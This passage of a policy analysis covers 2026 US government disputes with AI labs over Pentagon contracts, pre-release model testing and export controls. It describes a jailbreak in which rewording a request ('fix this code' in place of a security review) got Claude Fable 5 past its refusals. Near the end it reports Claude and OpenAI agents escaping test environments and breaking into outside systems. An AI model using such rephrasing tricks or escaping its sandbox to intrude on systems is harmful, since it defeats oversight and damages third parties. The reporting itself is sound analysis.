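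On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On free speech, he concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms, not because of what it said. Henderson dissented.

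The different statutes explain part of the conflict between the two courts. A company that trains its next model to refuse certain military tasks could be said to "manipulate" it without being an adversary or a saboteur. Katsas's concern is technically plausible, since developers do train models to refuse some requests, and tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. But the Pentagon would face this risk with any lab, and could limit it by keeping a version it had already tested. The judges also disagreed about the motive for the designation, which the difference in statutes does not explain.

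On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice the 2018 Act requires. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive branch.

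The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. The designation under the 2018 Act was still in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defense work.

### Refusing the terms and punishing the refusal

Almost everyone involved accepted that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, agrees that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business". But Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Only the Defense Production Act might have forced Anthropic to supply Claude anyway, and the government did not use it.

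The lawsuits were about what else the government could do to a company that refused.

| Government action | Legal position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ending the contract and buying from another lab | Anthropic accepts it |
| Excluding Claude from Pentagon systems and contractors' defense work | Unlawful under section 3252, according to Lin; lawful under the 2018 Act, according to the D.C. Circuit panel |
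| Ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude | Lin barred agencies from carrying out the order |
| Forbidding defense contractors to do any business with Anthropic | The government concedes that no statute allows it |

Excluding Claude from contractors' defense work is the hardest step to judge, because the Pentagon had a legitimate reason for it. If the Pentagon had ended only its own contract, Claude could still have entered military systems through contractors' software, with Anthropic's restrictions attached. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already gave officials ways to deal with subcontractors. The Pentagon could also have asked its contractors for software free of such restrictions, without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

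The government's later conduct makes it harder to believe that Anthropic posed a threat. In April, Anthropic gave officials access to Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. The White House discussed working with the company on it, and the NSA reportedly began using it. A defender of the designation could answer that searching for software flaws is less dangerous than relying on Claude in combat. But Michael had described Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might hide weaknesses in its models, and the NSA works with some of the government's most sensitive systems.

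## Government testing of models before release

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the Commerce Department had an agreement to test Anthropic's new models before release. Testing caused little open conflict until 2026, when Anthropic built a model so good at hacking that the company chose not to release it widely.

### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies.

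NIST presented the testing agreements as building on President Biden's executive order and the 2023 voluntary commitments. They remained in place after President Trump revoked the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised they would no longer limit innovators. But the institute had never had regulatory power, and CAISI continued to test models by agreement.

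Lutnick changed CAISI's priorities, telling it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. CAISI would also be the industry's main contact in government and would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. It therefore had to both help the companies and judge their products.

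On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match Lutnick's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

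### How a test works

A company usually trains a public model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs that watch conversations and block some of them. Both safeguards can hide what a model can do, so developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none. In its published tests, CAISI used American models through cloud services with the blocking programs switched off. The models could still refuse requests, so the scores may understate what someone could do with a stolen model after removing its refusal training.

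Evaluators measure both a model's abilities and how easily a user can get dangerous help from it. Hacking ability is fairly easy to score, because an attack on a test program either works or fails. Ability in biology is harder to score. In the biology test that CAISI has described publicly, evaluators ask sensitive questions and record how often and how fully the model answers, but not whether its answers are correct. This test can show that a model's safeguards are weak, but not that its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

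Other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place in classified settings, and their experts give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees only what CAISI chooses, or is allowed, to publish. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing reports on advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Value The Markets, 2026) attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both articles come from minor outlets, and CAISI published two more reports in July, but those were about Chinese models, so the instruction may have covered only American ones.

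NIST's announcements mention no power to delay a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that officials were not blocking releases under the May agreements, but that their reviews could affect how and when models came out. For example, a company that learned of a serious flaw a week before launch might choose to postpone the release. To force a delay, officials would need some other legal power.

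### A published evaluation

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what evaluators do in practice. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI therefore tested it after release, on its own servers. It compared GLM-5.2 with American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which most people could not use.

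One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it. It then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. Evaluators check for 16 results, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants, and the score is the percentage achieved across all 41 flaws. A second test uses hacking puzzles from a training site run by Arizona State University. In a third test, PortBench, the model rewrites a program in another language.

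| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Mythos Preview's lead in building attacks is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5's lead on the puzzles is within the margin of error.

CAISI combined results from several tests with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of success is then 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 percent when the two are equal. CAISI scaled the results so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing a task would have a 91 percent chance if it scored 400 points higher.

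By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. A single score can leave out important differences, though. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building browser attacks but no better at puzzles. An official worried about attacks on banks would want to know both results.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but across ten ExploitBench tasks it never refused to build an attack. Its refusals would not stop a determined user, because people who download the model can remove them.

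Independent testing also corrected developers' own claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which is not public. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI has a mission to promote American AI, which is a reason to check such findings carefully, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing DeepSeek's results.

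A July test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came closer to pre-release testing. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had put the model online on 16 July but did not plan to let people download it until later that month. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, British and American evaluators had the model attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to break into.

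### Mythos Preview and the official response

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Attackers could use such a model to break into software before its flaws were repaired, so Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, initially about 50, to let them fix their own systems first.

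*US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026) reports that the White House soon opposed a plan to add 70 more organizations to that list, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power. On 2 June Anthropic said it had added another 150.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives to warn them about Mythos. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director met with technology and security companies, then with their trade groups. The office was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test any AI model before federal, state or local governments used it, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). CAISI announced its three new agreements the following day.

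This was a large change for an administration that had revoked Biden's testing requirements on its first day. CAISI's later scores showed that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building attacks than the best models sold to the public, which suggests that officials had a real reason for the change. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the change but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

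### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him in the Oval Office. He called it off because he feared the text would weaken the American lead over China. He told reporters he would not do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). He signed the order twelve days later without a ceremony.

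Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the order nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, there were two notable differences. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14, and Trump settled on up to 30. He also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. The shorter window mattered to companies because a lab that waited three months could find that a rival had already released a better model.

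The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its main provisions, Trump told officials to:

- strengthen the cyber defenses of military, intelligence and civilian federal systems, starting within 30 days
- set up the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, also within 30 days
- look for existing grant money for AI that detects flaws, and hire more cybersecurity specialists
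- create a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days, with a threshold above which the NSA director would designate a model as "covered"
- design a voluntary framework with developers, also within 60 days
- give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers

Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered. It could then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners with the government. The purpose was to let operators of important systems, such as banks or power companies, find and fix weaknesses early.

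Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. A company that planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November could give officials access on 1 September, two months before public release. Press reports, including the one in Newsday, instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

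The framework was also narrower than CAISI's testing. Only hacking ability made a model "covered", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Trump gave the NSA the decision about which models were covered and did not mention CAISI, although he told the agencies to consult its parent body, NIST.

Trump gave up little by ruling out mandatory licensing. As Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute, and the order does not invoke one.

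Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "a step in the right direction" but worried that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies it was in disputes with, such as Anthropic.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was "complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff reviewed the finished version with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia employees took part, that the group discussed open-weight models, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

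Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from what Trump ordered officials to put in it. It is supposed to set rules for giving the government access to models for up to 30 days, including how officials protect a company's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. It is also supposed to explain how companies and officials choose trusted partners, but the public does not know who qualifies or whether a foreign government could. The threshold for a "covered" model is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

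The White House will not publicly release its framework for evaluating AI models, although Trump did not order officials to classify the framework itself and policymakers had expected to see it. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

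The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Several senators had written to the administration asking for details.

It is also unclear whether any model has gone through the finished framework. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but officials cleared it for wider release in July, before the framework was ready. A company that took part later might be unable to talk about it, because Trump told officials to include nondisclosure rules in the framework.

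Testing by foreign governments may have become harder to arrange. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute, which had tested Kimi K3 with CAISI two months earlier, might not get new models from either company. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Companies can still delay a release themselves. On 30 November Anthropic postponed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

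### Complaints about consistency and choice

OpenAI and Anthropic complained that the government reviewed models inconsistently. Ten days after Trump signed an order for voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Both companies hoped the framework would make reviews more predictable, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Partly in response, Bessent proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a significant say in safety reviews. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

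A framework can make reviews more consistent only if officials apply the same standard to every company, and secrecy makes that hard to check. A company may learn why officials designated its own model, but not whether they treated a rival's model the same way. In August, the Cato Institute (2026) objected that the White House was hiding the criteria, the companies involved, the trusted partners and the reasons for each result.

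There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to score below the threshold. That argument does not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, which are also secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish those rules. It also objects to the NSA director both setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. This would take time and money, but the centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

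Other critics think the framework is too weak because companies can opt out without penalty. In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026), a business consultant, notes that each developer decides whether to submit a model and when the 30 days begin. Goryachev argues that a review changes behavior only when the reviewer controls the timing. Officials would most want to test a reckless company's models, but such a company could decline to take part.

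The White House had already defended a limited program when Trump signed the order, posting that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because such government overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". This is a reasonable answer to a demand that officials test every model, but it does not address compulsory tests of only the few most dangerous ones, which critics could ask for instead.

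Several commentators make the opposite complaint, that companies cannot really refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the program as involuntary licensing in practice, citing the restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, because companies know what happened to Anthropic. The Next Web adds that companies cannot publicly challenge a secret threshold.

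The evidence for this is strong but indirect. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government restricted Anthropic's models, and Sam Altman publicly called the request "bad news". But Commerce did not restrict Anthropic for opting out of the framework, which did not yet exist. Refusing to take part carries no formal penalty, but a company may reasonably fear an informal one. If officials retaliated, the company could not sue under the order, which includes a standard clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights, and would have to rely on other law, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

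## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump chose voluntary testing for frontier models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for finding and repairing software flaws.

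Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company notified officials several times about the upcoming release and they did not object.

Anthropic and US officials already distrusted each other over access to the earlier Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), drawing partly on The Washington Post, reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications company soon after officials asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

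On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy mentioned the problem on a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

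Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross discussed the model with other officials on Friday. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but not describing it. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model.

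Dario Amodei joined three calls and argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to matter much. Cairncross and Bessent disagreed. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg story *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered customers abroad, foreign citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers by about 10 p.m.

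Amodei realized that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and he called Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Export law gave Lutnick no direct way to stop Americans from using Fable 5 in the United States, but the letter cut them off anyway because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

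### How a letter to one company can restrict a model

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately. The export regulations already let Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security send such letters, so the department can treat one as applying an existing rule to a single company. It does not have to publish a draft and wait for comments, as it might for a new general rule.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes Commerce's letter to Anthropic as unprecedented in its breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world. Commerce's earlier letters about chips concerned particular customers in China.

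Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that allows license requirements for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks there was a factual basis for worrying about those services, but knows of no precedent for using that regulation to restrict access in every country.

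The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company shows controlled designs to a French engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to France. If she becomes a permanent resident of the United States, she is no longer a foreign person under the rule, and her employer can show her the same designs without a license.

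This rule fits an Anthropic employee who works directly with a model's weights, but it fits a customer much less well. A customer sends a request over the internet to a model on a server she does not control, and she receives an answer but never the weights or the source code.

Access of this kind had not clearly counted as an export before. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. The House's January bill on remote access also suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover such access.

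Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access gives away the technology because foreign labs can use it for distillation, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. But under the regulations, giving a foreign person a program's object code (the version a computer runs) is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the risk of copying should make access count as a release for AI models but not for ordinary software.

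Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as those that help someone carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers about cooking or tax.

No court had settled these questions by the time the controls ended. Anthropic chose to negotiate. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

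### Congress asks about the process

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

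Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process.

He may be right about the regulation on military intelligence. His answer is less convincing for the section on emerging technology, which has its own consultation process. Officials from several agencies discussed Fable 5 on 12 June, but a formal review would have given other departments a chance to question the evidence before Commerce acted.

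### The evidence for each explanation

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter. Officials told reporters that they feared the jailbreak would let attackers use Mythos's hacking abilities. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, posted that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

The method was simple, according to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), which relies on Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but wrote repairs when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could use the same method to learn where the flaws were. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 also produced code that showed how to exploit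 a flaw.

Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help and that blocking it would only make the model worse at defense. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, partly because other models could do the same work. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

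These comparisons suggest that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves. Officials could still reasonably worry that if three words got around the safeguards for an easy task, a similar trick might work for a harder one. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposes testing this by trying the method on software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not, and seeing whether Fable 5 gives testers an advantage.

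An American official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the public has not seen the results. The official also said that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is harder to understand why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

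Another official gave a different reason on the day of the letter, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. This reason could justify a delay even if Fable 5's safeguards were excellent. But when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of the risks.

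In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its complaint about short notice is well supported, since even by the officials' account, only about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the letter.

The evidence for a misunderstanding is weaker. Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, but Anthropic kept Fable 5 online until the letter arrived. By then it knew what the government wanted. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

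Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the controls and saying they proved he was right to remove the company from the Pentagon. "They screwed us," another official said of Anthropic, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials also complained that the company had consulted an expert they considered a "radical Democrat". They made that complaint after the order, so it cannot explain the decision, but it suggests that some officials judged the technical evidence partly by the politics of the person giving it.

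However, a White House official said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Bessent and Wiles had been trying to repair relations with Anthropic, and officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before imposing the controls. Two weeks later, they also asked OpenAI to limit its next model. There is no good evidence that officials invented the danger. Distrust probably made them less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances, but the argument over the telecommunications company gave them a security reason for some of it.

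### Restoring access

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. The controls also cut off American allies. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to reports that thezvi quotes. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the controls conflicted with a program Trump had created in July 2025 to sell American AI systems to friendly countries. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

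Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because officials could choose who used it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

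The table compares the three letters using the passages reported by Axios in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, and by Sobhan in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

| Letter | License requirement | What Anthropic had agreed to | What Commerce could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
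| 12 June | Both models, for every foreign person | Nothing | Keep the controls "until further notice" |
| 26 June | Lifted for Mythos 5 at listed organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees; unchanged for Fable 5 | Work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models | Change the list at any time, or adjust the controls |
| 30 June | Withdrawn for both models | Detect and address security risks, work on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity | Reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments |

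These commitments are vague. The reported passages do not define the "protocols" or make clear whether Anthropic needs permission for its next release. Anthropic's own announcement on 30 June was more specific. The company said it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

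Anthropic had made broadly similar promises about testing and sharing information in 2023, but the government had no stated penalty for breaking them. Now Lutnick could respond to a broken promise by bringing back the license requirement. He also posted that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a word a licensing agency would use, but Trump had rejected licensing in his order four weeks earlier.

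### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

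OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request but did not think this process should become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The White House later cleared the model after technical tests, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

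OpenAI is not publicly known to have received a license requirement, so its decision was formally voluntary. It had been discussing the model with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown and may have agreed to some limits anyway. But it had just seen Commerce take Anthropic's models offline within hours after Anthropic resisted a request. The delay probably also hurt OpenAI less than the shutdown hurt Anthropic, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and so had no existing customers to take it away from.

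### Export law as a penalty for opting out

Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Lutnick used it to withdraw a product from the American public, ten days after Trump chose a voluntary system for reviewing such products. That system was not ready and would not have allowed officials to stop a release, but the export regulations let them act the same afternoon.

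Anthropic accepts that the government should sometimes have this power. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by outside experts and for the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks. But Anthropic wanted a law with a "transparent, fair, clear" process, and Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger it was supposed to prevent.

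In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. Trump had set no penalty for companies that stayed out of the framework, so Kessler was in effect telling them that export controls could be the penalty.

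## The September 2026 accord and the Super Intelligence Force

When officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, they were worried about people using AI to hack. By September they had a second danger to consider, because AI models had broken into outside computer systems during their developers' tests. The companies disagreed about how to respond, and President Trump signed a voluntary accord that the head of one company had reportedly drafted.

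### Escaped agents and calls to slow down

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Developers often measure how well an agent can hack by giving it imitation targets inside a closed test environment. If the environment has an opening to the internet, the agent can attack real systems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models got outside their test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers.

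Trump's June order let officials examine a model shortly before its release. That review could come too late for this problem, because these agents broke into other systems while companies were still testing them.

Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

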